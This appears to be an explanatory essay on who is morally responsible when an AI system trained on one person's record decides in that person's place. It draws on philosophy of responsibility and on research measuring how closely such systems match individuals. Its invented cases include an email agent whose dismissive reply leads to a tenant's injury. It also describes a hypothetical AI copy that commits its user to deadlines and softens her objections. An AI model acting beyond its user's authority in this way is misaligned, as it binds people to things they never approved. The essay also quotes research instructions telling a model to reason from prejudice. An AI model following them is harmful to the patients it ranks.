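# Who is responsible when an AI system decides in a particular person's place

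## The people involved and the kinds of responsibility

Some AI systems, called stand-ins here, imitate the judgment of one particular person and decide in that person's place. Developers fit a stand-in to records of what the person has chosen, said or written so that it gives the answer the person would probably have given, whereas ordinary decision software is designed to give the correct answer. This difference complicates the question of who is morally responsible when a stand-in works as its developers intended and someone is harmed. Some writers point to the person it represents, others to whoever relies on it or to the people who build it and choose whom it copies, and some doubt that anyone is fully responsible.

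### Three cases and five roles

Three invented cases will help to keep the question concrete.

In a triage example, an explosion injures thirty people near a small hospital with two surgeons. The hospital has bought an AI stand-in for an experienced army medic, which a company trained on her past decisions. The duty officer follows its ranking of the casualties, and a man ranked twelfth dies before a surgeon reaches him. The medic is abroad and hears nothing of it, but she would also have ranked him twelfth.

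In one medical example, a woman is unconscious after a stroke and cannot say whether she wants an operation that might save her life but leave her badly disabled. A system trained on her messages and medical records predicts that she would refuse. Her daughter and the doctors accept the prediction, the surgeons do not operate, and she dies.

A landlord with forty flats hands her correspondence to an agent, a program that reads and answers messages without waiting for her approval. It was trained on ten years of her letters. A tenant writes that the stair rail is loose. The agent replies that the rail can wait for the annual inspection, which is what the landlord has nearly always written herself. A week later the rail gives way and the tenant breaks a hip.

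There are four roles besides that of the person harmed. The copied person is the one whose judgment, values or habits the stand-in imitates. The principal authorises someone or something to act on their behalf, and need not be the person copied. The relying party decides to follow the stand-in's answer or to let the stand-in act. The makers are those who design, train and sell the system, and whoever chose what it copies.

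| Role | Triage | Treatment | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied person | The army medic | The patient | The landlord |
| Principal | The hospital | The patient, if she authorised the system beforehand; otherwise perhaps no one | The landlord |
| Relying party | The duty officer and the hospital | The daughter and the doctors | The landlord |
| Maker | The company, including whoever picked the medic | The system's developers | The agent's developers |
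| Person harmed | The man ranked twelfth | The patient | The tenant |

In Correspondence, one woman fills three of the roles, which is probably why the case looks the easiest. In Treatment, the copied person also bears the result, and it isn't obvious that anyone has harmed her, because if the prediction was right, she got what she would have asked for. Triage is the awkward case because the copied person, a medic, fills no other role and may never have heard of the hospital, let alone the man who died.

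### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did helped bring it about, whatever they knew or intended. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would condemn her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that moral responsibility always requires some causal involvement, but they count merely giving an order as involvement. By that broad standard, almost everyone in the table is causally involved. The medic's past decisions and the company's training of the system helped shape the ranking, and the duty officer chose to follow it.

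Moral responsibility seems to come in more than one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* sets out the exchange between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson that began the modern discussion. Wolf had criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever comes from their "real self", roughly the values by which they govern their own will. She objected that a traumatic childhood might have produced those values, in which case tracing the act to them is a superficial kind of judgment. Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that the judgment is not superficial, because an act that comes from someone's values reveals what that person stands for. This kind of responsibility is called attributability, and a person has it for acts that express their own values or character. The landlord's own letters, for example, put off repairs for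 ten years and show how little she values her tenants' safety compared with the cost of a joiner. It is much harder to say whether the agent's letter expresses her values in the same way.

Watson's other kind of responsibility is accountability. People make demands on one another and respond with blame, punishment or a claim for repair when someone fails to meet them. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarises the test as whether sanctions would be fair. Conduct can be attributable to a person even when sanctions would be unfair. Watson thought that a wrongdoer's cruelty might be fully his own, but that blame should soften if squalid circumstances had made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards he broke. In Triage, asking whether the duty officer is accountable means asking whether the dead man's family may fairly resent him and whether the hospital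 may fairly discipline him.

David Shoemaker added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). A person is answerable when others can rightly ask for the reasons behind what happened and assess them. In Treatment, the patient's brother can rightly ask the daughter why she accepted the prediction. She owes him a reply, though she may have an excellent one, in which case no blame follows. For Shoemaker, attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgment, and accountability concerns regard for other people. Someone may therefore be responsible in one sense and not in another, as the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, notes.

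In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Angela Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, rather than one of three. Shoemaker had compared two stories about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has been having affairs, and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thought her two reactions corresponded to two kinds of responsibility. Smith replies that George is answerable in both stories and that his failure is worse in the second. Nothing about George would have been different if Martha had lost her temper over the carnations.

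Their other disagreement bears more directly on stand-ins. Shoemaker thinks some deep attachments reflect on a person even if she can give no reasons for them, such as a mother's love for a son who turns out to be a serial killer. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. Smith adds that people aren't responsible for every trait that explains a great deal of their behaviour. For example, nobody calls a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder a coward because fear of contamination keeps her indoors. Now suppose that the medic tends, without noticing it, to move soldiers from her own unit up the list. A system fitted to her decisions may well reproduce the habit. On Shoemaker's view, the habit could be attributable to her even if she cannot justify it, whereas Smith would hold her answerable for it only if it reflects some judgment of hers about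 what counts as a reason. Smith may be right that ordinary moral life is more unified than Shoemaker makes it out to be, but the three labels are still useful for stand-ins, because the person whose values a decision seems to express, the person who can explain it and the person whom others may fairly blame can be three different people.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or repair, and it can exist without moral fault. A court might order the landlord to pay for the tenant's hip injury even if it found that the landlord had behaved reasonably. Smith treats the conditions for legal punishment as part of a different notion of responsibility, and Lauwaert and Oimann also set liability aside when they discuss moral blame.

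### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for what she did only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient on the usual view, though philosophers debate both at length.

On the traditional account, a person has control if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a story in which Black is ready to make Jones perform a certain act but never has to, because Jones does it unprompted. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. Many philosophers therefore ask instead whether the person acted on their own reasons. On either account, the medic had no control over the ranking on the day of the explosion, because nothing she did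 that day affected it. The duty officer did have control, at least formally, because he could have set the ranking aside. The landlord had no control over the particular letter, but she had a good deal over whether to hand over her inbox.

Lauwaert and Oimann think that this earlier control is enough. They describe a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he can properly be blamed because he had weighed the risk and accepted it. Lauwaert and Oimann are arguing against Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow, who require control over events already under way. Matthias and Sparrow conclude that learning machines open a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible though no one meets the conditions. The driver is a good counterexample to their requirement, but only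 because he knows about his seizures, so the argument from earlier control depends on the second condition, knowledge.

The encyclopedia's example for knowledge is a man called John who presses a button on a wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John must plausibly have been aware of four things:

- what he was doing, under a description that includes Mary and the treadmill;
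- its moral significance;
- its likely consequences;
- some permissible alternative, though not everyone accepts this requirement.

If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it.

The landlord never saw the message about the rail, so she did not know that she was refusing this repair, but she did know that the agent would answer repair requests much as she had. Some philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that to be responsible she must have foreseen exactly the kind of event that occurred. Others, such as John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough to foresee that somebody might get hurt, and on that view a landlord who automates her refusals very likely knows enough. Philosophers also disagree about whether she must believe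 she is doing wrong. Some think blame requires that belief, which would excuse a landlord who sees nothing wrong in making tenants wait. Others think she can be blamed as long as she is aware of the facts that make the act wrong.

Her ignorance of the message might be culpable, perhaps because she switched off the copies that the agent would have sent her. Zimmerman and others argue that she is to blame for not knowing only if she was to blame for switching them off, which requires that she was aware at that moment that it was wrong. Applied strictly, this regress argument excuses a great many people. Critics answer with the case of a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food. Most people would blame her, although the allergy was not in her mind at the time. Critics also point out that if blame required conscious awareness, anyone could avoid it by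 taking care not to think about what they were doing. This objection seems especially strong here, since not having to think about each decision is a large part of the benefit of delegating to a stand-in.

### Whether anyone can blame the system

The table does not list the stand-in itself as a party that might bear blame. The usual reason is that blame is addressed to someone. Watson described resentment and similar attitudes as an early form of communication, which is pointless if the recipient cannot understand a moral demand. Lauwaert and Oimann add that praise or punishment must be able to affect the recipient, in body or mind, and that present machines cannot be affected in this way. They do not think this capacity is enough to make something responsible, since a dog feels pain but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. They also allow that moral practices may change.

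Other arguments concern what the machine is. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires an agent who can take an action as their own and stand by it or repudiate it, as someone who breaks a promise can recognise the failure. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and samples from them. Keshet argues that the randomness in this process is not choice, and that any meaning in the output comes from the people who read it. Responsibility therefore stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. This argument depends on the contested claim that nothing in the model means anything to the model. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on such capacities, because it treats the standing to be held to a norm as something people confer within their own practices. *Moral Responsibility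 of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) argues that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because of how it came to have them. This last argument applies closely to stand-ins, since a maker chose in advance whose dispositions the system would have.

Some scholars disagree. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively allows that AI systems could bear responsibility under certain conditions, as companies do. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses current theories of responsibility to show how people might hold machines responsible. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, go furthest on attributability, arguing that what some systems do can express a lack of good will. They add that this does not imply deserved punishment or a duty to explain.

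Even if they are right, a family that wants an explanation or compensation still has to turn to people. Wasserziehr warns in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent also makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility.

### When there is no malfunction to find

After an accident with a machine, investigators normally compare what the machine did with what its makers intended, and if the two differ, they ask who caused the difference. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a soldier who orders a drone to fire on a man it has wrongly picked out because of a manufacturing defect. They suggest that most people would hold the soldier less responsible than if he had used a pistol. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, discusses stranger accidents, such as a lifting robot in a care home that wrenches a resident's shoulders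 when his unusual way of expressing his preferences coincides with the noise of a lawnmower. In both examples, the machine did something nobody wanted.

A stand-in works as its makers intended when its decisions closely match those the copied person would make. If the triage system had been a poor copy, it might have ranked the man twelfth when the medic would have ranked him third, and his family could have pointed to a defect and to the company that sold the system. But it ranked him twelfth because she would have done the same. Keshet remarks that a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, and anyone can confirm the malfunction by checking the temperature of the room. A stand-in is checked against the copied person, whose judgment may be harsh, biased or wrong. An engineer who compares the landlord's agent with her old letters will find that it wrote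 what she would have written. Harm caused by a stand-in looks less like a malfunction the more closely it imitates the person, and people who look for an error in the usual way find none.

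## How a system is fitted to one person's judgment, and how closely it matches

The three invented cases assume a stand-in that decides as its copied person would. Real systems partly do this. Some developers reduce a person to a few measured tendencies, such as caution or loyalty to their own unit, and steer a language model towards them. Others give a model the person's words or past choices and have it predict the next choice. After a harm, people will want to know whether the copied person would have decided the same way, and the published accuracy figures are less direct evidence of this than they seem.

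### Steering a model by measured attributes

The Triage case resembles In the Moment, a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2022) took the idea from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies. Developers compare an algorithm's outline with the spread of outlines that experts draw, and count the algorithm as comparable to a human if its outline falls within that spread. DARPA wanted a similar comparison for decisions on which trusted experts disagree. It now describes the programme as investigating whether people delegate more readily to "super intelligence", its current term for AI, when the system is aligned to individual humans.

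Later work in the programme builds on an early method that Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They interviewed triage experts, read earlier research and settled on six decision-maker attributes, which are measurable tendencies in how someone decides.

| Attribute | What a person high in it tends to do | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
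| Fairness | Treats patients alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrow range of outcomes, even if the average is somewhat worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who acted well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if some go without treatment | 21 |

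Cognitive scientists then wrote 62 dilemmas and labelled each answer as high or low in an attribute. In one, the only ambulance technician in a rural area has just loaded an armed robber when he learns that the clerk the robber shot is inside the shop, in equally serious condition. The ambulance can carry only one patient. The scientists labelled driving off with the robber as high in continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk as low.

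For each attribute, Hu and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for the model, one describing a decision-maker high in the attribute and the other a decision-maker low in it. The low-fairness instructions are to favour patients from the model's own group or of high social status, and they include the line "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". A developer trying to reproduce the medic's habit of moving her own soldiers up the list could use very similar instructions.

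A language model may answer differently each time it runs, so the researchers ran it five times under the instructions they wanted it to follow and five times under the opposite ones. Each answer's score is the number of times the model gave it under the wanted instructions minus the number of times it gave it under the opposite ones. Suppose the target is high continuing care. Under instructions for high continuing care, the model keeps the robber twice and switches to the clerk three times. Under instructions for low continuing care, it switches to the clerk all five times. The robber scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the clerk scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the system keeps the robber, although a majority vote of the first five runs would have chosen the clerk. The subtraction cancels the model's tendency to choose the clerk regardless of its instructions.

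Hu and colleagues measured success by alignment accuracy. In simplified notation:

accuracy = (1/6) × Σₐ (kₐ / nₐ)

Here nₐ is the number of scenarios that test attribute a, and kₐ is the number in which the model picks the answer with the target label. Every attribute counts equally, so each of the three protocol-focus scenarios has seven times the weight of each of the 21 utilitarianism scenarios.

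Without a target, the model Llama2-13B scored 49.4% against the high labels and 50.6% against the low ones. Any system that ignores the target will score about 50% on average, because an answer that isn't the high one is normally the low one. The instructions alone raised the scores to 79.6% and 76.1%, and adding the vote raised them to 83.0% and 86.4%. Falcon-7B, a smaller model, stayed below 50% on both even with the instructions and the vote.

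Whoever wrote each scenario decided which answer was high and which was low, and at least one colleague checked the labels. The experiment didn't copy any real person, so the scores of 83% and 86% show that the model could act out a tendency once someone had described it, but not how often it would agree with an actual medic.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) turned the approach into open-source software. For each decision, one function takes the scenario, the possible choices and an optional target profile, and returns a choice. Users can change the profile with a single setting. In the paper's demonstration, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. With no target profile, the system treats the thief first because his injuries are worse, but with the profile set to high moral desert, it treats the other person first. On the 62 dilemmas, four newer language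 models averaged between 66% and 75% with instructions alone. Two versions of Kaleido, a model designed to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, reached 81% and 83%.

A real medic has several tendencies at once, and they can conflict. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, deal with this by having the language model only score the options. It gives each option a number from 0 to 1 on every attribute, after seeing five similar examples with their scores, and a fixed rule then picks the option nearest to the target profile. The distance is

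d = √Σᵢ (sᵢ − tᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and tᵢ is the target's. Suppose that the medic stands at 0.7 for favouring her own unit and 0.2 for favouring blameless patients. An option that scores 0.9 and 0.3 lies 0.22 away from her, and one that scores 0.2 and 0.1 lies 0.51 away, so the system takes the former. The software company Kitware, which develops these systems for DARPA, describes the same separation of scoring from choosing in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026).

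The gains from the distance rule were modest. Adams and colleagues tested arbitrary profiles on two sets of questions with ready-made answers, one about morals and one about what makes a chatbot's reply good. With a large Llama model, the distance rule found the best-matching answer 59% of the time on the moral questions and 68% on the chatbot questions, compared with 55% and 57% for instructions alone. Both methods tended to become less accurate as the profile included more attributes. With all five attributes, instructions alone did no better than chance on the chatbot questions.

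In the Moment later moved to four attributes and to real people. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list them as follows:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened;
- affiliation focus, or how far someone favours patients close to their own military unit;
- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger;
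- search or stay, or how far someone looks for more casualties rather than treating those already found.

The researchers used test dilemmas to score people on these attributes and steered systems towards the four-attribute profiles of actual participants. The steered systems matched the profiles significantly better than unsteered ones, and this held across different language models. The test scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated casualties.

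This comes much closer to the medic in Triage, whose habit of favouring her own soldiers amounts to affiliation focus. But an unsteered model is easy to improve on, and two medics with the same four numbers could still disagree about who goes first. It is also unclear whether these four attributes are the right ones. In an answer to prospective contractors, DARPA (2025) was still asking for help identifying the attributes that matter: "We need to understand what to align to."

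Language models can also have trouble matching people near the middle of a scale. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) reran Hu and colleagues' method with GPT-4 and GPT-5. They invented three insurance buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, and tested the models on 1,000 choices for each. Overall accuracy was about 89%, but it was nearly perfect for the two extreme buyers, which implies roughly 70% for the moderate one. Mainali and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it is hard to describe a moderate attitude to risk without words that also describe the extremes. An older kind of system, which compares numbers with stored cases, did better on the moderate buyer. Most people are presumably nearer the middle than the ends, so the overall figure probably overstates how well this method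 would match an ordinary person's choices.

### Copying from a person's own record

The system in Treatment follows a different design. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a tool that would use population data to infer what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. Critics objected that the prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because it would not rest on her own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Savulescu responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fitted to one patient's own data.

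Developers can fit a model to a person's judgment in two main ways. They can put the person's record into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the record so that its internal settings change. Simpler statistical models can also make predictions about one person, using the relationships they learn between many people's circumstances and preferences.

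*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a trial of such simpler models on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. The models predicted whether each participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used data that a health record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth. The best accuracy was 70.6%, higher than that of the participants' own partners. About three predictions in ten were still wrong, and the daughter in Treatment could not tell whether her mother's was one of them.

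The P4 team has since built an early prototype that presents a person with invented scenarios and learns how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system. It does not state how many people took part, or whether they chose before or after seeing the system's suggestion. The order matters because people may well agree with a suggestion they would not have come up with themselves.

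More data about a person helps only if the model can use it. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 some of a synthetic patient's treatment choices and had it predict others. Accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models received 20 examples of a respondent's decisions about who should get a donated kidney, but their predictions of the respondent's other decisions showed little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82% in one setting and 76% in another, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

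The landlord's agent has an advantage because ten years of letters include many decisions of the kind it has to make. It may well match her closely on routine repairs. But an agent that matched her on 95% of 400 letters a year would still send 20 that she would not have written.

### What "85% as accurate" means

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to copy people from their own words. An automated interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person and gave it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a large US survey of attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

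Park and colleagues reported the result as normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (simulation's match with the person) / (person's match with themselves two weeks later)

The simulations gave the same answer as the participant 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.85. Someone who took 85% to be the share of matching answers would expect the simulation to differ from the person on 15 questions in every 100, but it differs on about 31.

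Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since it would be unfair to expect a simulation to predict answers that change from one fortnight to the next. But a system can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them, so a score of 100% would not mean that the copy was perfect. If a man says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random, his answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A system that always says yes will match him 90% of the time and earn a normalised score of about 110%, even though it never predicts his noes.

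Normalised accuracy also doesn't show how well a system could score without any information about the person. In a newer version of the study, run with Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found that predicting the most common answer for every participant matched their actual answers 59.3% of the time. Simulations based on interviews matched 69.4% of the time, and adding other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so predicting the most common answer would give a normalised score of about 75%. Interviews closed half the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency (10.1 of 20.2 points), and interviews and surveys together closed two thirds.

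The newer version also reports that the transcripts state the answer to about one question in ten and allow the model to infer the answer to about another four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half of the questions, the model presumably relies on its general knowledge of people similar to the participant.

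The simulations did worst at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much to share with someone else. None of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than guessing the group average for everyone, and adding interviews and surveys did not help. The simulated players favoured whatever earned the most too strongly. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves but not how they act when incentives change. This matters a good deal for stand-ins, because they are used for things people do, such as ranking casualties and answering tenants. An interview with the landlord might have portrayed a woman who takes repairs seriously, however she actually treated her tenants' requests.

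### Simulations that barely beat a stereotype

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave simulations of individuals, often called digital twins, a harder test. They used a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. Simulations built from it had looked good at first. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they were 71.7% accurate on held-back questions, or about 88% of people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared each person with their twin.

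The closeness score is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answers and their AI twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Scores on this measure run high, since even random answers score 0.63.

| What the model received | Closeness | Correlation with the real people |
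|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |

The correlation measures how well the twins reproduced differences between people, such as which people share more misinformation than others. Using five hundred answers improved the correlation a little, but it did not bring the twins detectably closer to the individuals than using age, income, party and a few similar facts did. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to the one between height and intelligence.

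Park and colleagues' newer results partly answer this criticism. They confirmed that a simulation given only demographic facts agrees more with a generic simulation (75%) than with the person it is meant to represent (61%). When the simulation was given interviews and surveys, it agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). The two projects differ in several ways, including the language models and the kind of data, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. A plausible explanation is that copies do well on questions close to those in the record and worse on unfamiliar ones. If so, the medic's stand-in should be least reliable in an emergency unlike any she had handled, which is when a hospital might most want it.

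Better models will probably narrow these gaps, but the results will still be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personalities from their writing, and found that a low average error often came from guesses that would suit almost anyone. GPT-4 did best, and only for some traits. To show that a stand-in copies a particular person, its maker therefore needs to show that it beats a generic model on the questions where that person is unusual.

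### Choices, tendencies and reasons

A stand-in can match a person's choices, tendencies or reasons. It matches a choice if it picks the option the person would pick in a given case. It matches a tendency if it leans the same way over many cases, for example by favouring the medic's unit about as often as she does. It matches reasons if it decides on the same grounds as the person would have.

| Work | What counted as a match | Kind of match |
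|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues; Ravichandran and colleagues | The answer that researchers had labelled high or low | Tendency, with no real person copied |
| Mainali and colleagues | The plan that suited an invented buyer's risk tolerance | Tendency, with no real person copied |
| McVay and colleagues | Closeness to a participant's four-attribute profile | Tendency |
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | The participant's stated wish about resuscitation | Choice, as stated in advance |
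| Park and colleagues | Survey answers, personality scores and moves in games | Choice and tendency |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers in new studies | Choice, and differences between people |

A system can match a person closely on one measure and poorly on another. Park and colleagues' best simulations tracked personality scores closely, with a correlation of 0.86, but predicted behaviour in the games no better than the group average did. A system could likewise favour the medic's unit as often as she does, but in cases where she would not.

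None of these studies tested whether a system's reasons matched the person's. Several of the systems produce explanations, but these are weak evidence of why the system decided as it did. In Hu and colleagues' method, the software takes a vote over ten runs, then shows an explanation picked at random from the runs that gave the winning answer. In Triage, the duty officer might read that the man ranked twelfth could wait because his breathing was stable. The medic might have ranked him twelfth for that reason or because he belonged to another unit, and an accuracy test would record a match either way.

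## The view that the person represented is responsible

Those who hold the landlord responsible for the letter about the stair rail argue that she accepted her agent's acts as her own when she gave it authority to answer for her. She did not write the letter, however closely the agent imitates her, but someone who sends a representative cannot normally disown the result because another person signed. People have long voted, sold property and even married through representatives, and others would have little reason to deal with representatives if the people who sent them could disown what they did.

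### Authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this idea in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He calls a representative an actor and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds their author. Authority is the right to perform an action, and it comes from whoever first had that right. An agreement that the actor makes with authority binds the author "no lesse than if he had made it himselfe". The author can also be to blame for what the actor does. If an actor who has promised to obey the author carries out an order that breaks the law of nature, by which Hobbes means the basic moral rules that reason can discover, then the author, not the actor, has broken that law.

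For Hobbes, an agreement made by an actor binds the author only within the authority the author gave. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing the extent of that authority does so at their own risk. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. When a group appoints a common representative, members who give authority without limit own everything the representative does in their name, while members who set limits own only what they allowed.

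These rules work less well when the actor is a machine. When a human steward exceeds his orders, his employer can disown the act and the steward has to answer for it. The landlord can likewise disown an act that exceeds the stand-in's orders, but most writers doubt that software can bear the blame. On Hobbes's account, therefore, there is a responsible person only while the stand-in keeps within its orders. Otherwise, someone has to either find another reason to blame the landlord or blame somebody else.

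Hobbes also recognised that some things can have a representative without being able to authorise one. An overseer can act for a bridge, but the overseer's authority comes from the bridge's owners or governors. Guardians act for children and for people who have lost their reason, but these people become authors of what a guardian did only if they are later able to reason and approve of it. The unconscious patient in Treatment is in much the same position. If she set up the system while she was well, she could be the author of its refusal. If her daughter and the doctors used it on their own initiative, the system represented her without her authority, even if its prediction was right.

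### Standing for someone and standing in for them

In *A Proxy Culture*, Floridi (2015) divides representation into two parts. A proxy both stands for something, meaning it refers to it, and stands in for it, meaning it acts or functions in its place. A photograph of dark clouds stands for the clouds but cannot do anything they do. Chicory coffee stands in for coffee, because people drink it instead, but it does not refer to coffee. People can deal with a full proxy in place of the original and still tell the two apart.

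In *Avatars as Proxies*, Sweeney (2023) uses this distinction to explain when a person is responsible for what a digital representative does. Someone who keeps your place in a queue stands in for you but does not stand for you, so you are not responsible for how he behaves. A robot with a camera and a screen showing your face stands for you, but you steer it yourself, so it does nothing in your place. Sweeney's clearest case of a full proxy is close to the landlord's agent. It is an avatar that learns from a growing record of someone's conversations and decisions, predicts what that person would do and acts without direct instruction.

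When an ordinary algorithm harms someone, it is hard to decide whether its designers, the people who selected the data or the organisation that used it are responsible. Sweeney thinks that a full proxy removes this difficulty, because its acts count as those of the person it represents. On this view, that person is responsible, so there is no responsibility gap of the familiar kind.

A representative's actions count as those of the person represented only within limits. In Sweeney's example, Bill sends John to vote for him at a council meeting, and John casts the vote but also picks a fight. The vote counts as Bill's, so he is responsible for its consequences, but the violence is John's. Bill and John probably never discussed these limits, because everyone knows roughly what a proxy voter is for.

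There is not yet a settled idea of what an AI stand-in with access to someone's inbox is for. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) imagine a designer called Maya, whose AI copy drafts her replies and attends minor meetings. It commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made directly. People may blame Maya because the system acted "as her", while the company that sells it denies responsibility because the system adapted to her data. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend limiting each permission to a purpose and letting Maya inspect and withdraw it. A system with permission to draft emails would then need separate permission to accept a contract.

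*From Role to Person* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which an agent represents an absent person to their colleagues but never impersonates them or commits to anything on their behalf. In Floridi's terms, it would stand for the person without fully standing in for them. This would leave the person with few acts to be responsible for, but the design would not help a landlord who wants an agent to answer her letters for her.

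Sweeney adds that a proxy's status depends partly on whether other people recognise it. If the council gradually starts to treat John as a member in his own right, Bill may stop being responsible for John's votes. Software can instead become a proxy gradually. A landlord might start with a program that suggests replies, accept one update after another and end up with a full proxy, without ever making the decision that the argument from authority depends on.

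### What the proxy does not know

Sweeney accepts that the person represented is responsible, but she regards this as a danger. A proxy often has to act without knowing what the person would want, which she calls the epistemic gap. For example, a voter may tell her proxy exactly whom to vote for, but then the candidate withdraws, or newspapers expose him as a fraud on the morning of the vote. A medical proxy may have to decide whether to give a patient's body to science, knowing that the patient wanted to donate her organs but also wanted a traditional funeral. A human proxy would weigh these facts and perhaps ask the patient's friends, but an AI stand-in would fill the gap with a prediction, and the person it represents might have to answer for something she would never have done.

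More detailed instructions would not close the gap, because nobody can foresee every situation. Sweeney also considers a proxy that declines to act whenever it is unsure. She objects that it would hardly ever act, because gaps are so common, and that doing nothing can also cause harm. For example, a tenant who gets no reply about a loose rail is no safer than one who gets a refusal.

A defender of the view can reply that people accept this risk when they delegate. Sweeney herself says that the person who voluntarily entered into the arrangement is the obvious one to hold accountable. Holding the landlord responsible also seems fair, because the agent frees her evenings and her tenants shouldn't have to bear the consequences of its mistakes. Lauwaert and Oimann's driver with epilepsy is similarly to blame because he knew the risk when he got into the car.

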